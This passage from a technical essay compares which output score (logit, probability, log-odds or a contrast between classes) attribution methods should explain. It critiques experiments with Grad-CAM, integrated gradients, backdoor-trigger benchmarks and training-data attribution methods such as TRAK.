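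They also had to correct the procedure. The original paper limits the total change in a pixel to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Wang and Wang told them that the actual limit was 0.003. The printed equations contain errors too. With n steps and a limit of ε, the corrected step from picture x^(i) to the next is

x^(i+1) = x^(i) + (ε/n) sign φ_t(x^(i))

followed by clipping each pixel to the range from max(x^(0) − ε, 0) to min(x^(0) + ε, 1), where x^(0) is the original picture. The printed version omits the step number from the picture whose gradient it takes. If we read it as the original picture throughout, ten small steps just add up to one large step. The printed clipping range also has max and min the wrong way round. This matters less, because n steps of size ε/n can't move a pixel further than ε anyway, so the only effect is that some values can fall slightly outside the range from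 0 to 1.

Even the larger limit is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file (1/255, or about 0.004), so the test measures the network's sensitivity to invisible changes. It also moves every pixel by the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient, so it uses only the signs of the map. In the four-class example, A's mean contrast is (2, 1.33, −0.67) and its weighted contrast is (0.84, 1.22, −0.73). The two rank the body and the head differently, but they would get the same result because their signs match.

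### A predictable winner

We can work out most of the result of the nudging test without running it. If s_i is the sign of the map at pixel i, a small nudge changes any score F by approximately

ΔF ≈ ε Σ_i s_i ∂F/∂x_i

This sum is largest when every s_i has the same sign as ∂F/∂x_i, so the best map for raising a score is that score's own gradient. The original gradient should do best if we measure the logit, and the weighted contrast if we measure the probability, because that contrast is the gradient of the probability divided by a positive number. The approximation gets worse for larger steps, but these steps are very small.

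The mean contrast behaved like the original gradient, as we would expect if the average logit of these networks hardly depends on the picture. Eriksson and colleagues print their formula for the mean contrast without dividing the sum of the other gradients by K − 1. If a network's logit gradients summed exactly to zero, this would not affect the test, because the original gradient would be multiplied by two instead of by slightly more than one, and its signs would stay the same.

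Accuracy is less predictable. A misclassified picture becomes correct when the correct class overtakes the leading class. If the correct class is the target, the max contrast gives the best direction for closing the gap with the leading class, but it ignores the other classes, and one of them may take the lead instead. The weighted contrast's better accuracy in Wang and Wang's test is therefore more informative than its better probability, although Eriksson and colleagues saw similar behaviour from the two contrasts.

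### Keeping part of the picture

In their other experiment, Wang and Wang blurred whole regions of each picture. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on five collections of similar classes: 200 bird species, 100 types of aircraft, 101 dishes, 102 kinds of flower and 196 car models. For each of the two most probable classes in a picture, they made one Grad-CAM map from the logit and one from the weighted contrast, both without the final ReLU. They then blurred everything except the pixels where a map was positive and, separately, everything except the pixels where it was negative.

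They measured the relative probability of the two classes, which is exp(z_1) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2)] for the first and one minus that for the second. Keeping the positive pixels should raise the relative probability of the class being explained, and keeping the negative pixels should lower it. The table gives the results for the runner-up, averaged over pictures in which its ordinary probability was above 0.1. The last row comes from the reproduction by Eriksson and colleagues.

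| Dataset | Unchanged picture | Positive kept, original | Positive kept, weighted | Negative kept, original | Negative kept, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |
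| Birds, reproduction | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The original maps did worst on birds. Keeping the evidence for the runner-up raised its relative probability to 0.406, and keeping the evidence against the runner-up raised it to 0.418, so the sign of the original map barely indicated which of the two species a region supported. The sign was much more informative on food, where the corresponding probabilities were 0.669 and 0.317.

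The runner-up probably gains even from its negative pixels because blurring most of a picture removes the leader's advantage and moves the relative probability towards 0.5. This makes the results for positive pixels harder to judge, since a useless map might also raise the runner-up from 0.29 to 0.4. Keeping random regions as a control would have shown how much of each rise came from blurring alone.

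The weighted maps did better in all 120 comparisons that Wang and Wang report. The comparisons also covered the most probable class, two other ways of filling the removed pixels (zeros and the average colour) and a second heatmap method, which multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell. However, the comparisons are far from independent. The weighted maps of the top two classes are nearly opposite, so keeping the runner-up's positive pixels leaves almost the same picture as keeping the leader's negative pixels. On birds, the runner-up's relative probability is 0.776 in the first case and 0.752 in the second.

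In the photograph that the network misclassified as a northern fulmar, blurring the pixels that counted against black-footed albatross should have raised that species' probability from 0.221. Blurring the pixels identified by the original Grad-CAM map lowered it to below 0.05, while blurring those identified by the weighted map raised it to 0.835.

One kind of map might mark larger areas than the other, so Eriksson and colleagues blurred equal numbers of pixels for both. The weighted maps still had a clear advantage. They also had an advantage with XGradCAM, where keeping the positive pixels gave the runner-up 0.504 with the original map and 0.785 with the weighted map.

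The experiment includes neither the mean nor the maximum, so it doesn't rank the weighted contrast against them. Leaving out the maximum matters because the relative probability of the top two classes depends only on the difference between their logits, which for either class is its max contrast. This measure should therefore suit the max contrast best, as in the nudging test. For Grad-CAM, Wang and Wang compare the three contrasts only through example pictures.

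Using only pictures with a fairly likely runner-up also favours the weighted contrast. Eriksson and colleagues tested the remaining bird pictures, in which the second species had a probability below 0.1. The leader's relative probability started at 0.985. Keeping the positive pixels left it at 0.981 with the original map and 0.979 with the weighted one. A near-tie is expected here, since 0.985 has almost no room to rise. Keeping the negative pixels, where the value had ample room to fall, lowered it to 0.442 and 0.351 respectively, so the weighted map still had an advantage, though a smaller one.

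### What an independent test needs

Eriksson and colleagues object that these tests all judge the maps by the class probability, so it is "very expected" that maps computed from that probability win. The objection applies more strongly to the nudging test than to the blurring test, because a gradient describes only small changes and may not predict the effect of blurring half a picture. The blurring test therefore shows that the weighted maps remain useful for large changes, but not that they would win under a measure that favoured neither map.

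The problem is hard to avoid because, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out, tests of this kind measure the model only through a chosen score, such as a probability or a logit. The choice of score can change the ranking of methods. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a method that explains a small language model's log-odds did clearly better when the researchers measured the fall in log-odds. When they measured the fall in probability, on a task where the model was only moderately confident, two methods that explain the probability did slightly better.

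Two recent papers recommend rules that make such comparisons fairer. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires all the methods in a comparison to explain the same function, since otherwise we can't separate the quality of a method from its choice of function. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes judging each map by the change in the score it explains. Both rules help us choose between methods for a given score, but not choose the score itself. Under Nguyen's rule, a logit map and a probability map could each pass its own test and still disagree.

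Choosing between contrast baselines requires keeping the attribution method the same while changing the baseline. It also requires a measure of success that doesn't come from the scores being compared, such as a feature that the researchers planted or the behaviour of a model after retraining. If no such measure is available, researchers can at least report the changes in the logit, the probability and the lead over the runner-up together, so that readers can see whether which baseline does best depends on the measure.

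The test should also contain features that support several classes. All the baselines will find a feature that supports only the target, but they give different attributions to features like the body in the four-class example, which adds 3 points to both A and B.

### Removing words from a sentence

Language models provide a clearer case against the raw logit, because some of them have large shared shifts. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested attributions of GPT-2's next-word predictions on 300 sentences. They zeroed the input tokens' vectors one at a time, once starting with the most relevant token and once starting with the least relevant. If the attributions are right, the probability of the predicted word should fall sooner when the most relevant tokens are zeroed first. A method passes on a sentence if the area between the two probability curves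 has the expected sign, so random rankings should pass about half the time.

AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation for transformers, passed the test on only 6% of sentences when applied to the raw logit, but on 99% when applied to the logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. GPT-2's target logits are around −100, and relevance propagation divides up exactly the number it starts with, so the raw-logit scores mostly reflected this arbitrary offset. Their total was negative in 99.5% of cases.

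A pass rate of 6% is much worse than chance, so the raw-logit rankings contained information but were upside down. Reversing them would swap the two curves and raise the pass rate to about 94%. Subtracting the average therefore mainly corrected the direction of the rankings. It may also have improved their order, but the pass rates alone show at most a small gain.

This test is less circular than those of Wang and Wang because it measures the probability, which neither version of AttnLRP explains. Chen and colleagues chose the probability because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. They also left out sentences where the model predicted punctuation or a line break, or gave no word a probability of at least 0.1. Without this filter, two thirds of the predictions would have been punctuation or line breaks, which become more likely as the context disappears.

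However, the test reveals little about competitors. Information Flow Routes, another of the methods tested, gives the same scores whichever word it is supposed to explain. It still passed on 99% of sentences, with a larger average area between the curves than AttnLRP (0.084 against 0.066). A method can therefore do very well by finding words that matter to the model in general. The result supports removing the shared shift from GPT-2's logits, but it doesn't show whether subtracting the mean is better than subtracting the maximum or a softmax-weighted average, which would also remove the shift.

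Nguyen measured how much the choice of score matters for integrated gradients. The experiment used 120 questions and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. For each generated token, Nguyen ranked the prompt tokens by their attributions to that token's logit, log-probability and probability.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
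|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The attributions for the probability and its logarithm agreed least, although the two scores always rise and fall together, because integrated gradients weights the path differently for each. Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error. On a subset of 60 questions, the median gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the score was 47% of that change, even with 200 steps, mainly because the model switched subnetworks along the path.

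Removing tokens in order of attribution beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens. However, Nguyen doesn't compare the three scores on this test, so the experiment shows that the choice of score matters but not which is best.

### Planted triggers

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, built a test in which they know what caused the prediction. The procedure has four steps:

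1. Add a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training pictures and label them all as one chosen class. The trained network then predicts that class whenever it sees the trigger.
2. Add the trigger to a test picture and compute an attribution for the chosen class.
3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with those of the clean picture. The number of replaced pixels equals the size of the trigger.
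4. Check how much of the trigger the attribution found, and whether the network still predicts the chosen class.

The planted triggers controlled the predictions almost completely. In the ImageNet network, for example, 99.8% of pictures with a half-transparent trigger received the chosen label. Accuracy on clean pictures was 71.7%, compared with 72.4% for a network without a trigger. Restoring clean pixels also keeps the picture more natural than blurring it or filling it with zeros.

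Yang and colleagues compared explanations of the logit with explanations of the probability, using nine methods on ImageNet, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

| Family of methods | Better at removing the trigger's effect | Better at locating the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps from feature maps, such as Grad-CAM | Probability | Probability |
| Gradients at the input | Varied | Logit |
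| Path methods, such as integrated gradients | Logit | Logit |

The differences were smaller in datasets with more classes. Yang and colleagues suggest that softmax spreads the probability more evenly when there are many classes, but three datasets can't establish this, since they also differ in picture size and content.

They also checked whether the choice of measure determined which method did best. They recorded how far restoring the pixels moved both the logits and the probabilities back to their values on the clean picture. Within each dataset, the methods performed consistently on both measures, whether they explained logits or probabilities. This suggests that circularity matters less when an experiment makes large changes to a feature with a strong effect than when it makes tiny ones.

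The same paper compared Wang and Wang's contrastive output with its preferred choices, probabilities for heatmaps and logits for the other two families. The results are hard to interpret. According to the text, the contrast did worse for Grad-CAM-type heatmaps, but the summary of the same experiment lists them among the methods for which it was competitive. Yang and colleagues left out the final ReLU, so in theory the weighted contrast and the probability should give Grad-CAM maps that differ only in scale and select the same pixels. Any real gap would have to come from rounding or from a different implementation of the contrast. The paper is also inconsistent about the path methods, which explained probabilities according to an appendix but logits according to the main text.

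A more basic limitation of the benchmark is that each trigger supports a single class, so it doesn't test the shared features on which the baselines disagree. The benchmark could be extended by planting two triggers, one that raises the logits of both the target and a competitor and another that raises only the target's. An attribution of the target's lead over that competitor should highlight only the second trigger, while an attribution of the raw logit should highlight both.

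### Opposite advice on logits and probabilities

Lerma and Lucas recommend the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found. They suggest using probabilities for path methods. For Grad-CAM they suggest logits, because the gradient of the probability can vanish when the network is nearly certain. They argue mathematically and show example heatmaps, but don't test their recommendations on a benchmark.

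For Grad-CAM, the two positions are compatible. A small gradient makes the whole map fainter but doesn't change the ranking of its pixels, and the trigger benchmark uses only the ranking. Vanishing gradients would affect the benchmark only if they became too small for the computer to represent accurately. They are a bigger concern for someone who compares the strength of maps across pictures.

The disagreement about path methods is partly about what an attribution should achieve. Lerma and Lucas want two networks with identical probabilities to receive identical attributions, which integrated gradients can't guarantee if it explains logits. They also point out that a path method can use the probability's gradient at earlier points on the path, before the network becomes certain. Yang and colleagues ask which score finds the trigger in a particular network. If the shift shared by all of that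 network's logits is small, as it seems to be in ordinary image classifiers, the logit's theoretical weakness may matter little in practice.

The number of points along the path may also have favoured the logit. A probability can stay near 0 for most of the path and then rise to 1 over a short stretch, which contains almost all of its gradient. Yang and colleagues used 50 points per path for integrated gradients, but only 5 for some variants that average over several reference inputs. If the rise took up 4% of the path, about two of 50 evenly spaced points would fall inside it, while 5 points would usually miss it. A logit tends to change more gradually, so fewer points are enough. Repeating the comparison with many more points would show whether this explains the result.

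Neither paper tests path methods on the log-odds or the mean contrast. Both scores would meet Lerma and Lucas's requirement that networks with identical probabilities get identical attributions, and neither levels off as the probability approaches 1. They could therefore combine the advantages of the two options, but we don't know how well they would find a trigger.

### Tracing facts to training documents

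The strongest independent evidence on the choice of score comes from data attribution, where researchers can remove the highest-ranked training examples and retrain the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* compares cross-entropy with the negative log-odds. For a single token with predicted probability p, the cross-entropy gradient is the negative log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − p. A document's score combines many tokens, so cross-entropy gives less weight to those that the model predicts confidently, even when they state the fact in question.

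The researchers first created a test with known answers by fine-tuning a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts. One task taught it new functions that always return the same value. Each fact had 50 documents that stated it, and the training set also contained irrelevant documents that imitated the format of the questions. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it, so a good attribution should rank those documents first. The table gives the share of them found by a simple method, which takes the dot product of the gradients of the question and the document.

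| Tokens counted in each document | Cross-entropy | Negative log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ten highest-scoring | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Changing the loss helped, but the perfect result also required ignoring most of each document. Across six methods and all settings, the two changes together raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The test may be easier than real cases, because each invented function has a unique name. A keyword search that uses no gradients also did well.

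The retraining test used an existing collection of real facts. Removing the documents ranked highest by TRAK, a more elaborate gradient method, lowered the retrained model's factual accuracy by 8% when TRAK used its usual score. The drop was 40% when it used the negative log-odds. For EK-FAC, which approximates the effect of removing a document, changing the loss and counting only the top tokens increased the drop from 30% to 46%. The researchers measured the accuracy of a new model rather than the loss or log-odds that produced the ranking, so these results aren't circular.

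But they don't settle the choice between the mean, maximum and weighted contrasts. Cross-entropy and log-odds weight the competitors identically at each token, so the experiment tests only how much each token should count. For images, a similar test would involve retraining a classifier on pictures with the highlighted pixels removed. Yang and colleagues object to such tests because retraining produces a different network from the one the attributions explain. The objection is weaker for data attribution, where the question is what a model would have learned without certain documents.

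## What the model's confidence does to the attributions

The gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds differ only in their confidence factors, which are p_t(1 − p_t), 1 − p_t and 1 respectively.

| Score | p_t = 0.01 | p_t = 0.66 | p_t = 0.99 | p_t = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0099 | 0.224 | 0.0099 | 0.000001 |
| Log-probability | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
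| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the target's probability, p_t, rises from 0.66 to 0.999999, the log-odds rise from 0.7 to 13.8, but the log-probability's factor shrinks 340,000-fold. The probability's factor peaks at 0.25, when p_t is one half, and shrinks when the target is either very likely or very unlikely.

A small factor is correct when the goal is to measure how much the probability depends on a feature. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the log-odds by 3. A probability of 0.66 then falls to 0.09, but a probability of 0.999999 falls only to 0.99998, so the attribution should be much smaller in the second case.

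Every pixel in a single heatmap is multiplied by the same factor, so rescaling the map to the range 0 to 1 removes it. The factor causes problems when it becomes too small to compute with, or when a method adds up gradients that have different factors.

### A blank heatmap

Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classified with a probability above 1 − 10^−15. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when applied to the logit but not when applied to the probability. Cai attributes the failure to vanishing gradients. In exact arithmetic, scaling would restore a map however small its values, but two details of the computation can prevent this.

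Software that scales attribution maps often adds a small constant, such as 10^−7, to the number it divides by, to avoid dividing by zero. A map whose highest value is 10^−15 then stays close to zero after scaling.

Rounding can also remove the target's part from the computed gradient. In the common 32-bit number format, any probability above about 1 − 3 × 10^−8 becomes exactly 1, which makes the target's coefficient, p_t(1 − p_t), exactly zero. The competitors' coefficients, −p_t p_s, remain nonzero because the format can store very small numbers accurately.

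Suppose we subtract a constant 20 from the logits of B, C and D in the four-class example. A's log-odds rise from 0.67 to 20.67. The competitors' shares stay the same, so the gradient should still be proportional to (0.84, 1.22, −0.73). Rounding instead makes it proportional to (−2.16, −0.78, −0.73), which is the competitors' part alone. All three values are negative, so Grad-CAM's final ReLU would leave an empty map.

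The log-odds avoid this problem if the software computes them from the logits, as z_t minus the log-sum-exp of the others. Computing log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) from the rounded probability would divide by zero.

### Adding the raw logit back

Cai's remedy is the ReST score, z_t + log p_t. Its gradient is

∇z_t + (1 − p_t) [∇z_t − Σ_(s≠t) α_s ∇z_s]

The first term doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident, so ReST still highlights the axolotl. But the weighted contrast in the brackets falls from about 25% of the mixture at a probability of 0.66 to 1% at 0.99 and 0.0001% at 0.999999. For a very confident prediction, the ReST map is therefore almost identical to the raw logit's map.

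ReST therefore has the raw logit's weaknesses, including its sensitivity to shared shifts. If a picture shows a cat and a dog and the network gives the cat a probability close to 1, ReST will highlight the dog whenever the raw logit's attribution does.

The log-odds have neither weakness. The dog's map gets full weight if the dog has most of the remaining probability, even if little remains. In the four-class example with the lowered competitors, ReST gives (3, 2, 0), the same as A's raw logit, while the log-odds give (0.84, 1.22, −0.73).

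Cai tested ReST against the logit and the probability, but not against the log-odds, using Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In one test, Cai multiplied each picture by its heatmap, which darkens everything the map doesn't highlight, and measured the predicted class's probability. In another, Cai multiplied the picture by one minus the heatmap, which darkens the highlighted parts. All results are percentages.

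| Score explained | Average fall, highlighted parts kept | Pictures whose probability rose, highlighted parts kept | Average fall, highlighted parts darkened | Average heatmap value | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 30.20 | 23.72 | 42.20 | 27.58 | 77.80 |
| Probability | 32.55 | 21.41 | 38.89 | 28.87 | 76.38 |
| ReST | 18.71 | 33.92 | 51.90 | 38.68 | 77.22 |

ReST did best on all three measures of probability, but its heatmaps were 40% brighter on average than the logit's. A brighter map keeps more of the picture in the first test and removes more of it in the second, so it has an advantage in both. Cai acknowledges that a map highlighting almost everything can get nearly perfect scores when the highlighted parts are kept. The raw logit came first on the combined score, which penalises bright maps.

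The maps that explain the probability did worst on the three measures of probability, which is surprising because those measures test the same score. Blank maps may be part of the reason. Multiplying a picture by a blank map leaves only black, and darkening the parts that a blank map highlights changes nothing, so each blank map gets the worst result in both tests. Cai doesn't report how many maps were blank.

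The ablation also has a small inconsistency. Its ReST row matches Cai's results for ShapleyCAM, the second-order method. The figures for Grad-CAM with ReST elsewhere in the paper differ from that row by at most 0.16, which is too little to affect the comparison.

### Steps along a path

The target's probability changes along the path of integrated gradients, so the confidence factor gives the steps different weights.

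Suppose the log-odds rise from −6 to 2 along a path that we divide into two steps of 4 points each. The head contributes 3 points to the first step and 1 to the second, and the body contributes 1 and then 3. At the midpoints of the two steps, the log-odds are −4 and 0, so the target's probability is 0.018 and 0.5 respectively. Evaluating the factor at these midpoints gives the following attributions.

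| Score | Weight of first step | Weight of second step | Head | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Log-probability | 0.98 | 0.50 | 3.45 | 2.48 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

The head and body tie under the log-odds, but the head ranks first under the log-probability and the body ranks first under the probability. The log-probability gives more weight to evidence that makes an unlikely class plausible, and the probability gives more to evidence that takes a plausible class past one half. Neither gives much weight to evidence added once the network is certain. This may be why the two scores' attributions agreed so little in Nguyen's experiment.

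The reweighting is weaker when the probability changes less along the path. In the four-class example, A's probability rises only from 0.25 to 0.66, which is why integrated gradients gave similar ratios of body to head for all three scores.

The earlier points on the path help keep the map from going blank, as Lerma and Lucas point out, but they don't prevent the reweighting. Explaining the log-odds removes the confidence factor, although the competitors' shares still change along the path.

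### Subsets of features

Shapley values don't need gradients, but the network's confidence affects them in a similar way. If a subset of features has already made the network certain, adding another feature can hardly raise the probability.

Suppose that the log-odds are −2 without any features, that feature a adds 6 and that feature b adds 2.

| Score | Change when b joins the empty subset | Change when b joins a | Shapley value of b | Shapley value of a |
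|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Log-probability | 1.43 | 0.016 | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| Probability | 0.381 | 0.016 | 0.198 | 0.680 |

Feature b adds 2 to the log-odds whether or not a is present. Its effect on the probability is 24 times as large without a as with it, because a alone already brings the probability to 0.98. Feature a gets three times as much credit as b for the log-odds, 3.4 times as much for the probability and 1.9 times as much for the log-probability.

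The Shapley values for the probability reflect a real interaction, because either feature makes the other less necessary. But that interaction comes entirely from the softmax, since the two features contribute independently to the log-odds. Someone who wants to know whether the network itself combines two features should explain the log-odds.

### Margins and log-odds for training examples

The same choice of score arises in data attribution. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained networks on many random subsets of a training set and recorded each network's output on a test picture. They fitted a linear model to predict this output from which training examples were in the subset. Each example's weight in the linear model is its attribution.

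Ilyas and colleagues chose the correct-class margin as the output, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest incorrect logit. This is a max contrast, and the class with the highest incorrect logit can change from one trained network to the next. They first considered recording only whether the network was right, but this ignores its confidence and suits a linear model badly because it has only two values. They also considered the loss and the probability, and used a heuristic to choose the margin. The margin's advantage over a probability is that it has no upper limit, so the contributions of many examples can keep adding up.

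The CIFAR-10 experiment used 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the data. The linear models' predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average outputs of networks trained on new subsets. For half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training pictures, identified by the attributions, was enough to make the network misclassify the test picture.

Training so many networks is rarely practical. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, estimate the attributions from the gradients of a few trained networks, which was 100 to 1,000 times faster for similar accuracy. They start from logistic regression with two classes, whose single logit is already the log-odds. For a training example i with a positive label, removing it lowers the logit of a test example x by approximately

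xᵀ (XᵀRX)⁻¹ x_i × (1 − p_i)

Here X contains all the training inputs, p_i is the probability the model assigns to example i's correct label, and R is a diagonal matrix of the factors p_i(1 − p_i). The formula omits a denominator that corrects for the example's own effect on the fit. The factor 1 − p_i comes from the gradient of the training loss, which is almost zero for an example the model already predicts correctly with near certainty.

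The confidence factor thus enters on the training side, even though the output being explained is the log-odds. TRAK extends this to many classes by treating each prediction as the correct class against all the others. If f is the correct class's log-odds, then

−log p = log(1 + exp(−f))

which is the loss of logistic regression with two classes. The log-odds are therefore a natural output for a softmax classifier, since they turn its loss into one for which statisticians already had a good approximation.

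*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes how to apply TRAK to language models by averaging the output over the predicted tokens. The printed algorithm gives this output as p / (1 − p), apparently omitting the logarithm. Taken literally, this formula would give more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently, whereas cross-entropy gives them less. The gradient of p / (1 − p) is the log-odds gradient multiplied by p / (1 − p), so a token with probability 0.99 would get 99 times the weight of one with probability 0.5.

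### Documents that the model has memorised

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues, questions the training-side factor. In their test with invented facts, each question has a one-token answer. The answer's confidence factor is the same for every document, so the only confidence factors that affect the ranking are those of the documents' own tokens.

Their proof shows that the length of the log-odds gradient with respect to the logits stays between 1 and √2, however confident the model is. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as confidence grows, which can reduce a token's contribution to almost nothing. In one document, using log-odds moved the highest scores to the tokens relevant to the question, which raised the document from rank 582 of 1,000 to first.

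The rise in recall from 0.01 to 1.00, with log-odds and only the top ten tokens, came from a single model. The next table averages results over models trained with different numbers of documents per fact. It covers the invented functions and a task in which the model learned rules for sorting everyday objects into two queues. The single-model result used the dot product, a simple method. EK-FAC also takes the curvature of the loss into account.

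| Method and task | Cross-entropy, mean of all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, mean of all tokens | Log-odds, sum of all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, functions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Dot product, functions with distractors | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Dot product, sorting rules | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC, functions with distractors | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

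Changing the loss was enough for the functions when there were no distractors, but with distractors the mean failed under both losses. The distractors, which imitate the questions, have about 12 tokens, while the real documents have around 250. Averaging therefore divides a real document's score by a much larger number, and part of the apparent benefit of selecting tokens came from removing this length penalty. Summing the log-odds scores of all tokens already raised the dot product's recall to 0.85.

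The distractors are also where the confidence factor does the most harm. TRAK multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. This multiplier was 0.007 to 0.009 for the real documents, which the models had memorised, and 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors. The distractors therefore got about 20 to 30 times as much weight, and TRAK ranked a distractor first for every question.

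Such strong memorisation probably exaggerates the benefit of log-odds. The models were trained on each document between 4 and 200 times, and in the three that Yu and colleagues tested on general knowledge, accuracy fell by 16 to 30 percentage points. A model that is trained on most documents only once during its main training would predict their text less confidently, so the factor would vary less.

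### Removing the factor on real facts

The gain on an outside benchmark suggests the benefit isn't limited to invented facts. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 300 million parameters on 1.56 million examples made from encyclopedia sentences. They chose 50 facts, removed the 11,522 examples that each method ranked highest for those facts, and retrained the model eight times. The table gives the average drop in accuracy on the facts, in percentage points.

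| Method | Usual score | Log-odds | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |

TRAK's 4.9-fold gain is the clearest evidence about the factor, because TRAK already used log-odds gradients and the only change was to drop its multiplier. Selecting the top tokens hardly mattered here.

A method can cause a larger fall in accuracy while finding fewer of the documents that state the facts. Removing every example that annotators had marked as stating one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The log-odds version of TRAK removed just 24% of those examples but lowered accuracy by 40 points. The same removal also lowered accuracy by about 12 points on other facts of the same kind but barely affected facts of other kinds. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model learns a general pattern of answers from some highly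 ranked documents, rather than a single fact.

This result is also the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the formula for logistic regression, 1 − p_i is part of the estimated effect of removing an example, so dropping it should make the estimate worse. Yu and colleagues found the improvement by experiment and did not derive it. One possible reason is that the gradient at the end of training measures how much an example would still change the model, not how much it changed the model earlier.

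That may not be the whole explanation, because including gradients from earlier in training did not fix cross-entropy. TracIn adds up gradients from eight saved versions of the model, but on the functions without distractors it raised the recall of cross-entropy only from 0.07 to 0.21. With log-odds, both TracIn and the dot product reached 1.00. The first saved version came an eighth of the way through training, so it may already have been too confident.

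### From training examples to input features

These gains don't carry over to an ordinary heatmap, where the whole input shares one factor.

The closest parallel in input attribution is a language model's answer of several tokens. Suppose one word in the prompt adds 4 points to the log-odds of a token with a probability of 0.99, and another adds 1 point to those of a token with a probability of 0.5. If we add up gradients of the log-probabilities, the first word gets 0.04 and the second gets 0.5. If we add up gradients of the log-odds instead, they get 4 and 1, which reverses their order.

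Either order can be right. The sum of the tokens' log-probabilities is the log-probability of the whole answer, so it suits finding which small change to the prompt would most affect the chance of getting that answer. The sum of their log-odds isn't the log-odds of the answer, but it gives full weight to a name or number that the model predicts with confidence, which may be the part of the answer that most needs explaining.

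Log-odds also give full weight to confident tokens that need no explanation, such as punctuation. On the outside benchmark, every answer included two formatting tokens that the model predicted almost perfectly, and Yu and colleagues left them out of all the scores. An attribution of a longer answer would need a similar rule for which tokens to count.
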